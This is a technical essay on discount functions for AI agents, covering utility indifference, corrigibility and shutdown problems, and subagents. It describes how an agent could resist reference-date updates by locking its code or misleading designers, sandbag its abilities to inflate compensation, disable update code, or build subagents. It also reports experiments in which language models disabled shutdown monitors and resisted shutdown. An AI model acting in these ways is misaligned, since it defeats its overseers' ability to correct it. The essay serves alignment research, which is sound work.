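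Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, described a closer parallel to Bostrom's primordial goo. They found that universes 13 billion years old outnumber those 13.7 billion years old, like ours, by a factor of more than e^(10^60). Even observers one minute younger than us vastly outnumber us. Because the measure favours young universes so strongly, the typical observer is what they call a "Boltzmann baby", which formed by a rare quantum fluctuation in the hot early universe, without waiting for stars, planets or evolution.

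An exponential discounter reaches similar conclusions because it values early cases more, whereas cosmologists using this measure reach them because they count more observers at early stages of their universes. Under the measure, we should expect to see background radiation hotter than the observed 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so Bousso and colleagues reject it. A discounter's weights are not predictions, so no measurement of the age of the universe could show them to be mistaken.

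Some proposed fixes are like measuring the discount from the agent's own creation. *Hierarchies from Landscape Probability Gradients and Critical Boundaries* (2023) describes the "stationary measure", which gives universes an extra factor that grows exponentially with age and exactly cancels the bias towards young ones. Bousso and colleagues had tried several modifications of the original measure and found none that agreed with observation. *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022) traces the paradox to a starting assumption that concentrates probability at the last moment before the cutoff, and recommends one that favours no moment.

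Cosmologists have not settled on a measure. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) says the problem is not fully solved, although most approaches lead to similar conclusions. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) still lists youngness among inflation's conceptual difficulties.

The two problems are most alike in a puzzle about sleepers. In the version in *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020), observers in an endlessly expanding space set an alarm that gives them an even chance of a short or a long sleep. When they wake, it seems they should give each possibility 50%. Yet a measure that counts only events before a cutoff time includes far more people waking from short sleeps than from long ones. Some physicists have inferred that time must end, so that many of the long sleepers never wake.

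In *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, Guth and Vanchurin (2011) argue that time need not end. They attribute the imbalance to "time-delay bias", which favours outcomes that observers learn about sooner. Suppose the number of people going to sleep doubles every hour, and a fair coin toss decides whether each person sleeps for one hour or three. People waking now from a short sleep went to bed an hour ago, while those waking from a long sleep went to bed three hours ago, when a quarter as many people were doing so. Short sleepers therefore make up four fifths of those waking at any moment, even though the coin is fair.

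An exponential discounter whose weights halve every hour from a fixed time would bet as if earlier times were more likely. Suppose it wakes after either one hour or three, and knows that both are equally likely. A payment on waking is worth four times as much to it after the shorter sleep, so it would accept a bet that pays one unit if it slept for one hour and costs it 3.9 units if it slept for three.

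## Which discount functions stop early times from dominating?

Early times dominate under an exponential discount because its weights grow without limit going back in time. A discount function whose weights never exceed 1 prevents this. The agent came into existence only once, so the probabilities of all its possible creation dates add up to 1. Multiplying each probability by a weight of at most 1 keeps the total at or below 1, however slowly the probabilities fall for earlier dates. Early dates can still matter if the agent could achieve far more by acting then.

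### Five functions with a highest weight

Bostrom suggested a discount that plateaus towards the past, or a time-symmetric one that peaks at a past date, but he gave no formula for either. In *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, Armstrong proposed replacing the exponential's past weights with something much smaller, such as zero. He said his first instinct as a mathematician was to make the weights decrease into the past just as they do into the future.

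Five formulas cover these suggestions. T is the reference date, r is the discount rate, and c, in years, sets the width of the last curve.

- **Cut-off:** D(t) = 0 before T, and e^(−r(t−T)) from T onwards
- **Plateau:** D(t) = 1 before T, and e^(−r(t−T)) from T onwards
- **Smooth plateau:** D(t) = 1/(1 + e^(r(t−T)))
- **Symmetric exponential:** D(t) = e^(−r|t−T|), where |t−T| is the distance from T in either direction
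- **Symmetric with slow tails:** D(t) = 1/(1 + ((t−T)/c)²)

The table compares them with the plain exponential, e^(−r(t−T)), for a continuous rate of 10% a year (r = 0.1) and c = 10. The last column gives the total weight of all the years before T.

| Discount function | T − 100 years | T | T + 100 years | Total weight of an infinite past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential | 22,026 | 1 | 0.000045 | Infinite |
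| Cut-off | 0 | 1 | 0.000045 | 0 |
| Plateau | 1 | 1 | 0.000045 | Infinite |
| Smooth plateau | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 0.000045 | Infinite |
| Symmetric exponential | 0.000045 | 1 | 0.000045 | 10 |
| Symmetric, slow tails | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0099 | 15.7 |

All the functions except the slow-tailed one weight the next century almost identically, so a designer can change the weights for the past and still keep a steep discount on the future. The smooth plateau is at half its full height at T, but 50 years before T it is within 1% of full height.

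The infinite totals for the two plateaus matter if an agent can influence the whole of an endless past at once, but not if it is only unsure when it was created. Suppose an AI values objects made in any age and expects early AIs to make some in trade. On a plateau, a deal for one object per century and a deal for one per millennium both have infinite total value, so the AI cannot compare them by their totals. The symmetric functions give both deals finite totals.

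The slow-tailed function also decays slowly into the future, where its weight shrinks roughly as 1/t². Like a power discount with the same exponent, it gives a finite total if resources stay constant but an infinite one if they grow as t³. The slow decay also makes a steep discount less effective as a safety measure. With c set to one second, the weight takes about 32 million years to fall enough to cancel a 10^30-fold gain, compared with 100 seconds for an exponential with a one-second half-life.

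### An agent that may be 3,000 years older than it seems

The table uses the earlier example of an agent that seems to have come into existence in 2030 but gives one chance in a billion to 970 BC. It shows how much the early case counts per unit of value at stake, relative to the likely case. This is the probability of the early case multiplied by the ratio of the two weights, again with r = 0.1 and c = 10.

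| Discount function | T = 2050 | T = 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential | 2 × 10^121 | 2 × 10^121 |
| Cut-off | Both years have zero weight | 0 |
| Plateau | 10^−9 | 1.1 × 10^−6 |
| Smooth plateau | 1.1 × 10^−9 | 1.1 × 10^−6 |
| Symmetric exponential | 5 × 10^−140 | 6 × 10^−134 |
| Symmetric, slow tails | 5 × 10^−14 | 6 × 10^−13 |

If T is 2050, both possible creation dates lie on the plateau and have the same weight, so the early case counts for one part in a billion, in line with the evidence. If new evidence made the two dates equally likely, the agent would give them equal importance.

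The symmetric functions discount the earlier date more heavily, which can also distort the agent's choices. Suppose the agent finds overwhelming evidence that the year is 970 BC. With a symmetric exponential centred on 2050, it would still choose the project that pays off only if the year is 2030, unless the odds in favour of 970 BC exceeded about 10^130 to 1. With a symmetric function that has slow tails, odds of about 18,000 to 1 would be enough to change its choice. The symmetric exponential therefore stops the agent from fixating on improbably early dates but makes it fixate on dates near T, even when those are extremely improbable.

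These figures assume that the agent's work pays off in the year it is done. An agent that existed in 970 BC could instead save its output for 3,000 years and use it at T, when the weight is highest. If its savings could grow a billionfold by then, the early case might matter as much as the likely one. Bounded weights don't prevent this, because the advantage comes from the extra time for savings to grow.

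### The pull of the reference date

The second column of the table shows that when T is 1960, the plateau still makes the early case about 1,100 times as important as its probability suggests, because 2030 is 70 years after T and has a weight of only e^(−7), or 0.0009. For the same reason, an agent 70 years after T could make its work about 1,100 times as valuable if it could go back and do it at T. The cut-off and the symmetric exponential leave this gain unchanged. Under the smooth plateau, the gain is a factor of about 550 at T and approaches 1,100 at earlier times.

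The new functions limit this pull. At 70 years after T, the most the agent could gain by getting back is a factor of about 1,100, so it would not give up its ordinary work for a chance smaller than about one in 1,100. But the maximum gain grows as the agent gets older, and after 700 years it is a factor of about 2.5 × 10^30.

Slow tails make the agent much less eager to return to T.

| Chance of getting back to T | Search begins: exponential after T | Search begins: slow tails |
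|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 69 years after T | 316 years after T |
| One in a trillion | 276 years after T | 10 million years after T |

A designer can't avoid this trade-off just by changing the weights before T. The gain from going back to T is D(T) divided by the current weight, so steeper discounting eventually gives the agent a stronger incentive to return.

Armstrong noticed a related gap in his own proposal. The agent might create subagents that research time travel and bring extra resources back to the present, where their work would have a high weight. He suggested an upper bound on utility at each point in time, which the designers could raise for later times. If the agent can already achieve one unit at T and the bound is five, the subagents can add at most four units at T, however many resources they bring. The bound would not help much with a plain exponential, because four units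 at the big bang would still outweigh everything the agent could do today.

### Waiting on the plateau

An agent on a plateau doesn't care when something happens, as long as it happens before T. If T is 2050, an agent working in 2030 has no reason to finish a project in 2031 rather than 2049, so any slight advantage from waiting will make it wait. Suppose its resources grow by 2% a year and it can use them only once. It keeps them until 2050 and then uses them, because from that date the discount rate exceeds the growth rate.

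A smooth plateau makes this change gradual. Its discount rate is r(1 − D), which is 1.2% a year in 2030 and 5% in 2050. The same agent would use its resources around 2036, when the rate passes 2%.

If T lies before the agent's creation, the flat part affects only its attitude to earlier times. An AI would then choose between trading partners by what each is likely to provide. If both dates in the earlier example lie on the plateau, the partner with an even chance of having existed is worth 500 billion times as much as the one with a one-in-a-trillion chance. However, the plateau does not make the AI prefer partners with ordinary values, so it would still trade with AIs from a very early epoch if they were plentiful and had strange values.

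### A peak at T

A symmetric function can direct the AI towards a better period. Bostrom put the peak in the past because designers could place it where they expect the highest density of human-friendly AIs. With r = 0.1, an object made a century before or after the peak, T, counts for only 1/22,000 as much as one made at T. That peak is too narrow if suitable AIs might have arisen over billions of years, because nobody could guess the best century.

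A narrow peak in the distant past would also bring back the original problem. If T were a billion years ago and r were 0.1 per year, today's weight would be about 10^−43,000,000, and the agent would again accept extremely small chances of reaching the past. If r were one in a billion per year, returning to T would multiply the weight by only 2.7. With slow tails and a c of a billion years, the factor would be 2. A designer who wants to favour a distant period therefore needs a discount so gentle that it barely limits the agent's planning over the next million years.

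Armstrong joked that his symmetric slope would end up "making the present the most important time ever". Putting the peak at a date T in the near future makes T the most important time instead. If T is 2050, the weights rise by about 10% a year until then, so the agent has a negative discount rate. In 2030, it would accept seven units of harm to gain one unit in 2050, since it values that unit as much as 7.4 units in 2030. After 2050 it becomes impatient, and would rather have one unit immediately than seven units 20 years later. It would therefore hoard resources for two decades and then spend them quickly.

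A discount function whose tails fall off slowly also has a flatter peak. With c = 10, every weight within three years of T is above 0.9. The discount rate is zero at T, rises to 10% a year ten years later, and then declines.

### The date becomes part of the goal

Moving T doesn't affect an agent's choices under a plain exponential, but it can change them under the new functions. Suppose an agent with a plateau must choose between 10 units in 2040 and 15 units in 2050. If T is 2050, both options have full weight and the agent chooses the 15. If T is 2040, the later option is worth 5.5 and the agent chooses the 10. A programmer who enters the wrong year would therefore give the agent a different goal.

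The example also shows how stationarity fails. With a plateau that ends at T, delaying two options equally can change their ranking only if the delay moves one or both of them past T. The agent would wait ten years for the 15 units if both options came before 2050, but not if both came after it. It still keeps to its plans, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem guarantees for any fixed date. It would have endorsed from the start both waiting in 2035 and refusing to wait in 2055, though an observer might think it had changed its mind.

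### Do people discount the past?

Whether the weights on times before T should fall, level off or be zero depends partly on whether past value should count at all. Past value rarely affects choices, but Caplin and Leahy (2000) argued in *The Social Discount Rate* that it matters for welfare, because people look back on their choices and may regret them.

Their simplest model has two periods. In period one, a person values the consumption stream at u(C₁) + β · u(C₂), where β is the discount factor for the future. In period two, the person values the same stream at δ · u(C₁) + u(C₂), where δ is the weight on the past. The two rankings always agree only if δ = 1/β, which is exponential discounting extended to the past. For the rankings to agree, then, a person who discounts the future must give the past more weight than the present.

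Caplin and Leahy find it hard to accept the implication that a 30-year-old cares more about an apple eaten at age three than about one to be eaten today. With β at 0.9, the childhood apple would count 17 times as much. They think it more plausible that people discount the past, as when someone is glad that a dull lecture is over. They also suggest that forgetting is a reason to discount past pleasures, just as the chance of dying is a reason to discount future ones. Forgetting would not be a reason for an AI that keeps complete records to discount the past.

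Caplin and Leahy report that an exponential curve fits the decay of memory rather well, although a power function, which falls more slowly at long times, may fit better. Yi, Landes and Bickel (2009), in *Novel Models of Intertemporal Valuation*, later tested formulas from research on memory decay as models of how people value past and future outcomes.

Discounting both the past and the future produces regret without any change of plan. Suppose β and δ are both 0.9, and a person can have 10 units this year or 10.5 next year. They take the 10 now, because the later option is worth only 9.45 to them. A year later, the 10 they received is worth 9 to them and the 10.5 they gave up would be worth 10.5, so they wish they had waited. They still never abandon a plan for the future, because their weights on future years are exponential. Caplin and Leahy call this retrospective time inconsistency. The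 regret can affect behaviour only if the person can change the past or anticipates the regret.

They then ask how a social planner should treat a person whose successive selves disagree. Considering only the present self is a "dictatorship of the present", so they also give weight to later selves. Suppose a life has eleven periods, each self discounts both the past and the future by 10% per period, and the planner counts all eleven selves equally. The first and last periods then each get a total weight of 6.9, and the middle one gets 8.4. The length of the life, rather than a designer's choice of date, determines where this time-symmetric discount peaks. If the selves give the past no weight, the total instead rises from 1 in the first period to 6.9 in the last.

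Giving later selves a small weight is enough to remove the planner's discount entirely. With β at 0.95 and an endless life, a planner who gives each later self one twentieth of the present self's weight values consumption equally in every year.

### Saving for a future self

In *Backward Discounting* (2017), Ray, Vellodi and Wang use a symmetric exponential to describe how people anticipate regret. Their typical person cares about her current self and also about the self she will be at a special age T, such as retirement, who will look back over her life. If the current self gets a share α of the total weight, a person aged t gives consumption at age s the weight:

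α · e^(−ρ(s−t)) + (1 − α) · e^(−ρ|s−T|)

Suppose she is 30, T is 70, ρ is 2% a year, and she cares equally about both selves. She discounts at about 0.8% a year at first. At 50 her current self's impatience and her older self's backward discount cancel out, so her rate is zero. Just before 70 it is about −0.8%, and just after 70 it jumps to 2%. So at 30 she plans to make sacrifices in late middle age and enjoy the results once she retires, much like the agent that hoards for 2050.

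She won't fully carry out this plan, because her current self moves forward in time and remains impatient about the immediate future. Ray and colleagues show that her preferences are consistent only if she puts all her weight on the self at T. The weights then become the symmetric exponential with a fixed reference date, which fits Lattimore and Hutter's theorem.

Ray and colleagues also estimate how much such a peak could affect saving. In one example, the person retires at 65, lives to 80, and foresees that her later selves will not follow her plan. At 30, she saves 47% of her current income if she cares equally about both selves, compared with 34% if she discounts in the standard way. They offer these figures as an illustration, not a realistic forecast.

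Ray and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from a Danish survey, where the estimated discount rates were 25.1% for people aged 41 to 50 and 38.7% for retired people. Their model predicts a rise at retirement. But they acknowledge that an earlier model based on mortality and declining fertility also produces lower rates in middle age, so the data don't show that people discount backwards from a special date. The published version, *Past and Future* (2024), explains the weight on the past through memories of earlier consumption, which contribute to a person's present happiness.

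### Bias towards the future

Philosophers have studied a more extreme attitude to the past. In a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, you wake up in hospital and don't know whether you had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow. In either case, a drug removes your memory of the pain afterwards. Parfit expected people to hope they had the ten-hour operation yesterday. Anyone with this preference gives an hour of pain yesterday less than a tenth of the weight of an hour of pain tomorrow. Someone who gives past pain no weight has a cut-off discount function whose reference date moves with the present.

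The evidence that people go this far is mixed. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2020 study in which adults preferred pain to be in the past when the amounts were equal, but usually not when the past pain was greater. In a 2022 study, most participants hoped for ten painful events in the past over one in the future when they imagined having permanent amnesia, but they showed no clear preference when they imagined that their memories would soon return.

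People who seem to care about past pain may be trying to avoid painful memories. Shardlow and colleagues tested this by asking people to weigh a painful experience against the memory of it. Participants gave the memory more weight relative to the experience when the pain was past than when it was still to come. Their preferences and reasons varied widely, so no single weight for the past describes everyone.

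Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate report that people discount both past and future outcomes according to how far away they are, and usually prefer a future outcome to an equally distant past one. They found that this preference can reverse when the payoffs are low or the distances are large. A symmetric discount captures the effect of distance but not the usual preference for future outcomes.

People may also disregard the past partly because they can't change it. Latham and colleagues (2020), in *Future bias in action*, gave 1,462 participants scenarios in which they could affect their own past experiences. Participants were significantly less biased towards the future in these scenarios, although much of the bias remained. This weakens the case for giving ordinary human indifference to the past to an AI that might find a way to affect it.

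The traditional view is that it is irrational to prefer nearer pleasures to later ones but acceptable to care less about past ones. Greene, Holcombe and colleagues (2021) call this the hybrid view in *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Event*. Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue in *Against Time Bias* that this combination is untenable, and that anyone who rejects the preference for nearer pleasures should be neutral about all times. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* looks for kinds of arbitrariness that both biases share. A function with a fixed T is especially open to this kind of objection because it singles out one calendar date, which even people who care less about the past do not usually do.

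Weights for the past can also affect ordinary choices, as Dougherty points out, if an agent is unsure how its past went and wants to insure itself against bad news. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it collected 40 units last year or none. It can take a bet in which it gains 10 units if it collected none and loses 10 if it collected 40. The bet would change its possible totals for the two years from 0 and 40 to 10 and 30. An agent that dislikes risk in its total would accept if last year had full weight, but would refuse if last year had no weight, because it would then see only an even chance of gaining or losing 10. An agent that maximises its expected total would be indifferent.

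None of these positions supports weights that grow towards the past. A neutralist would make the weights constant, and a defender of future bias would make past weights smaller than present ones. However, people's bias seems to depend on the order of their own experiences, not on calendar dates. Someone about to travel back 300 years for a painful operation would still dread it. By contrast, a designer who uses a cut-off wants the AI not to care about anything it could do in the past, even if it had a way to get there.

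## Can the reference date move with the agent?

A cut-off at a fixed date works well at first, but the agent's incentive to return to that date grows every year. Armstrong proposes moving the date forward at regular intervals, or even continuously, by replacing the agent's utility function with one that gives little or no weight to anything before the present. The designers also compensate the agent for the change, so that it has no reason to resist or seek it.

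### One update, step by step

Suppose an agent runs for three years, produces 10 units a year, and discounts at 10% a year from 2030. On 1 January 2031, the designers remove the weight on 2030 and reset the weight on 2031 to 1.

| Year | Output | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2031 | 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2032 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Discounted total | | 27.1 | 19 |

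Writing E for the agent's expected value, the compensation is:

C = E(old utility | no change) − E(new utility | change) = 27.1 − 19 = 8.1

From then on, the agent maximises the new function plus 8.1. The constant adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect any later choice. *indifference utility functions* writes this as a single function, which equals the old utility if the change fails and the new utility plus C if it succeeds.

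Without the constant, this combined function would be worth 27.1 if the agent blocked the update and 19 if it didn't, so the agent would give up as much as 8.1 units to block it. If the designers had instead set the new weights to 2 and 1.8, allowing the update would be worth 38, and the agent would try to make sure it happened. The constant that makes the two outcomes equal is 8.1 in the first case and −10.9 in the second.

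The first term of C makes sense only if the change might fail. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) therefore sends the signal for the change through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. The method grew out of *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which considers a person ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of trouble. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator, but an indifferent one would gain nothing by doing so.

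The steeper the discount, the more frequent the updates have to be. With yearly updates and a 10% annual discount, going back to the last update multiplies the value of the agent's work by at most 1.11, so trying to go back is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. With an update every ten years, a 35% chance is enough. At a discount of 90% per second, an agent that has missed its updates for one minute would try even with a 10^−60 chance of success.

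Resetting the scale matters if the agent is unsure of the date. The earlier agent assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to having come into existence in 970 BC. If the designers only remove the weights before the present, whenever that is, this early case still dominates the agent's decisions. Also setting the present weight to 1 reduces the early case's influence to one part in a billion.

### The time between two selves

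In the example, the new weights for 2031 and 2032 are the old ones divided by 0.9. Only the ratio between them matters, so the agent keeps its plans for those years. Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency does not restrict the weights of past times, so the designers can change those freely. A moving hyperbolic discount would still cause reversals, and compensation would only stop the agent from trying to prevent them.

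The two selves disagree only about 2030, which the earlier self weights fully and the later self ignores. This disagreement usually has no effect, because nobody in 2031 can change what happened in 2030. It matters if the agent might still find a way to influence 2030, or if it can act in advance to stop the update.

In the earlier example, the agent's weights start at its creation and it has a 0.1% chance of travelling back. After an update, it would spend year 100 doing a unit of ordinary work instead of trying to go back. On its first day, the agent counts that change as a loss of about 0.00097, so it would sacrifice up to that much that day to prevent the update, perhaps by locking its code or by misleading its designers about whether the update had worked.

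A constant added to the new utility function has no value to an agent that judges everything by the old one. The designers therefore have to build the promise of compensation into the original function. Otherwise the agent would treat the first update as a threat to its goals.

When the weights start at the agent's creation, the agent has very little to lose. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that even if self-preservation helps with one of an agent's goals, it may conflict with others, such as respect for people's preferences. This objection has some force here, because an agent that cared even slightly about its designers' wishes would probably accept a loss of a thousandth of a unit.

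But if the weights extend back to the big bang, the agent would lose a huge amount of expected value, and C would have to be just as large. If the past is infinite, the old expected value may be infinite too, which leaves C undefined. Armstrong requires either bounded utility functions or an agent that can produce only a bounded amount of utility. The designers can avoid the problem by giving zero weight to times before they first switch the agent on.

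### Helpers that return to the present

Regular updates to the reference date don't stop the agent from building subagents that research time travel and return with extra resources. When the agent decides to build one, the present still has full weight. The next update changes the agent's goal but doesn't automatically change the subagent's.

Suppose an agent can give up one unit in 2030 to build a helper with a 0.1% chance of returning to 2030 with enough resources to produce 5,000 units. The helper's expected value is 5 units, so the agent builds it. Even if the helper needs a thousand years of research before it can travel back, the discount doesn't reduce this value, because the benefit arrives in 2030.

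With Armstrong's cap on utility at each moment, this helper would not be worthwhile. If the agent already produces 10 units in 2030 and the cap for that year is 20, the helper is worth at most 0.01 units, much less than the agent gives up for it.

The cap doesn't deter an agent that can build helpers for less than 0.01 units, and an AI might be able to copy itself for almost nothing. A lower cap would reduce what helpers could gain, but it would also remove the agent's reason to do better by ordinary means. With a cap of 20, an agent that found an honest way to produce 30 units in 2030 would gain nothing from the last ten.

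Raising the cap over time, as Armstrong suggests, can give the agent an incentive to save its resources for later. If the discount is 10% a year, this would happen when the cap rises by more than about 11% a year and the agent's resources can keep pace, because the discounted cap then grows with time. The agent's total utility over endless time would also have no upper limit, so the compensation might again be undefined.

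Another approach is to detect any subagents the AI creates. In *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong imagines taking a slice of space and time and asking which part would be most valuable to know about or change. A powerful AI should stand out, and a sudden jump in importance from one place to another might reveal that it has created a subagent. The method might not detect a small laboratory working quietly on time travel until it was close to succeeding.

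Later in 2015, Armstrong wrote in *The subagent problem is really hard* that designers can motivate an AI to let them switch it off, but that this achieves little if its subagents keep running. His *tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis* lists partial remedies, such as restricting what the AI can output, limiting its impact on the world, or making sure that its subagents stay aligned with its values. If alignment included receiving the same updates, a time-travel helper would abandon its mission at the next update.

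### No reason to keep the updates working

A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its designers' attempts to correct it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study an agent with a shutdown button, which they treat as a simple case of correction in general. They want the agent to pursue its ordinary goal until someone presses the button, and then to shut down. It should neither prevent nor cause a press, and any new agents it builds should also obey the button.

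Compensation makes the agent shut down when told to, but gives it no reason to preserve the shutdown mechanism. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software for heavy construction machinery. The agent could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the agent's shutdown button, but it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so, because the compensation rises to offset any utility it loses if the machines keep running after a shutdown.

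The same applies to an agent with a moving discount. If deleting the code that receives updates let it produce an extra 0.01 units, its expected total would rise from 27.1 to 27.11, so it would delete the code. The designers might not notice for decades, because the agent would treat the future exactly as before until it was old enough to start searching for a time machine. They would have to inspect the update mechanism to find the fault earlier.

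The designers also need to compensate the agent for the right alternative. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple scheme that gives the agent the utility it would expect to receive once it has reached a place where people can shut it down. The agent may still take a different route if that route is better overall, so the paper suggests giving it the utility it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown. The paper also finds that the simple scheme fails to make the agent preserve its shutdown properties in subagents.

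### Acting as if the update will fail

Before an update, the compensated agent maximises its old utility as if the change won't go through, even if it knows that the update is coming. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this a "seamless transition".

This can make the agent waste opportunities. Suppose it can gain 4 units now or wait until after the update and gain 5, and only the old utility function values these units. It waits, because it plans as if it will still have that function later. After the update, it no longer values the 5 units, so it never collects them. Armstrong acknowledges the related problem that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value only in the future for a tiny gain now.

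Moving the cut-off causes less waste than most changes of goal, because the old and new functions value everything after the update in the same proportions. Waste arises only when the agent plans to return to a period that will carry no weight after the update. In 2030, for example, it might postpone a job because it thinks a later self could come back and do it better, but after the update that self has no reason to go back.

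Soares and colleagues describe a stranger effect, in which the agent tries to "manage the news". Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 units. But it can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The agent receives that amount as compensation when the button is pressed, so it expects 10 units whichever way the coin lands, and it builds the arm.

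An agent with a moving discount could do the same by letting updates through after bad luck and blocking them after good luck. This trick doesn't work if the designers fix the dates in advance and the agent can't interfere, because an update then isn't evidence of how well things are going. Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might estimate what would have happened without a button press, rather than what tends to be true when there is no press, but they left this idea for future work.

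The forecast of the new utility is another weak point. A LessWrong article also titled *utility indifference* reports that an argument by Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein is believed to have exposed a flaw in one version of the method. The article warns against putting a minus sign in front of a utility function. The compensation formula does this, so a lower forecast of the new utility means higher compensation. If the designers made this forecast themselves, the agent in the first example could hide some of its abilities so that they expected it to get 15 units instead of 19. They would then set C at 12.1, which is 4 units too high.

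### Attempts to solve these problems

Soares and colleagues called the problem "wide-open" in 2015. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still describes designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. It says that some learning algorithms can handle being interrupted repeatedly without the interruptions distorting what they learn, but that this is guaranteed only in the limit of long training.

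Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims that his method for getting an agent to accept updates works for nearly any goal without reducing performance. The agent can refuse any update without sacrificing anything, so it gains nothing from more wasteful ways of preventing one. Its immediate reward for each action is the value the action would have under the old goal if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it chooses the action that is best under the old goal and accepts the update.

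The August 2026 version of the paper tests the idea on three language models. The models had to write code that could pass its tests only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When prompted to pursue the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they still tried to cheat in 92% of cases. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it doesn't show what effect the method would have in training.

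Hudson also extends the method to helpers by penalizing the agent for creating any that refuse updates. The proof assumes that the designers know which actions create such helpers, but identifying those actions is the hard part of Armstrong's problem. Even with the penalty, an agent might build a time-travel helper that accepts updates, since it values the helper as if no update would reach it. The next update would end the helper's search, but the agent would already have wasted resources building it.

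Other proposals make safety more important than any amount of ordinary success. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utility functions in strict order and puts the task last. An agent that ranked its updates above its task in this way would keep the mechanism working even if the past had a weight of 10^630,000,000. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose utility does not depend on the task.

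Strict priority can also go wrong. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. The main theorem in *Core Safety Values* covers only a single step, but it seems to limit this danger, because the best policy leaves the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged instead of raising it without end.

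Thorstad doubts the difficulty is as great as many researchers suppose, and argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of 13 language models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. In a later test by researchers at DeepMind, resistance disappeared when the instructions explained how the models should let themselves be shut down. These results come from language models that had a task to finish, so they provide little evidence about an agent with an explicit discount function.

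### A separate utility function for each episode

A simpler design avoids updates by dividing the work into short episodes and running a new agent in each, with a utility function that covers only that episode. A final term penalises the agent if it is still running afterwards. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each worth between 0 and 1 unit, and the penalty is 10,000 units. If the agent has a way to shut down for certain, the best policy fails to do so with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, because at any higher probability the expected penalty would exceed the ten units the agent could gain.

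The agent knows this schedule from the start and its goal never changes, so it needs no compensation. If every step within the episode has the same weight, the agent gains nothing just by going back a few steps. The limit of one unit per step also acts as Armstrong's cap, because a helper returning from the future could add at most ten units to the whole episode.

The design still depends on a reliable clock and a reliable way to shut down. An agent that is unsure of the time might keep working in case the episode hasn't ended. An agent that failed to shut down would care about little except the finished episode, so it might still look for a time machine.

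It also doesn't make the agent accept correction during an episode. Suppose the agent has ten minutes to do a job and can make itself safe from interference in two. If it would lose all its reward in an early shutdown, it would use those two minutes to protect itself whenever it thought the chance of an early shutdown was above 20%.

The main drawback of an agent that values only the current episode is that it has no reason to plan beyond it. An agent with a moving 10% discount still gives next year 90% of this year's weight, but a single-episode agent gives it none. It would put up a building that collapses the day after the episode ends if that building were slightly cheaper and nobody could detect the flaw before then. It might also help another agent with a dangerous long-term plan in return for a little assistance today. The designers would have to do the long-term planning themselves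 and judge each short piece of work by its later effects.

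## Does the chosen form survive uncertainty about which universe the agent is in?

A designer who gives an agent a discount half-life of one second, or a utility function that stops at a deadline, assumes that the agent knows where its history begins. AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, then writing as Squark, dropped this assumption in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015). She considered an agent that gives some probability to every universe a computer could generate and, because it is updateless, never discards any of them. Such an agent cares about the distant future even if its utility function gives that future almost no weight.

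### A prior that favours simple universes

Kosoy treats a universe as an endless string of zeros and ones that records its history from the first moment. The agent needs a prior, a probability for each universe before it sees any evidence. Kosoy uses the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. A universe's prior probability is the chance that a universal computer, one that can run any program, prints that universe's history when given a program whose bits come from coin tosses. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the probability.

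The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about a million bits long. A universe's prior probability is roughly 2^−K. K depends on the computer, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that switching to another universal computer changes it only by a constant. The paper treats the choice of computer as an open question.

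Kosoy also requires the utility function to be bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) shows that with unbounded utility, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, though the paper notes that one of its assumptions may be implausible. Kosoy explains in a comment that this happens because, as programs get longer, the largest utility they can produce grows faster than any computable function, while their probability only halves with each added bit.

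### Gliders in every universe

Kosoy's example is an agent that lives in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a fixed rule works out each cell's next state from its neighbours. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid, and the agent wants as many gliders as possible in the region it can influence:

U = Σ β^t · (number of gliders at time t)

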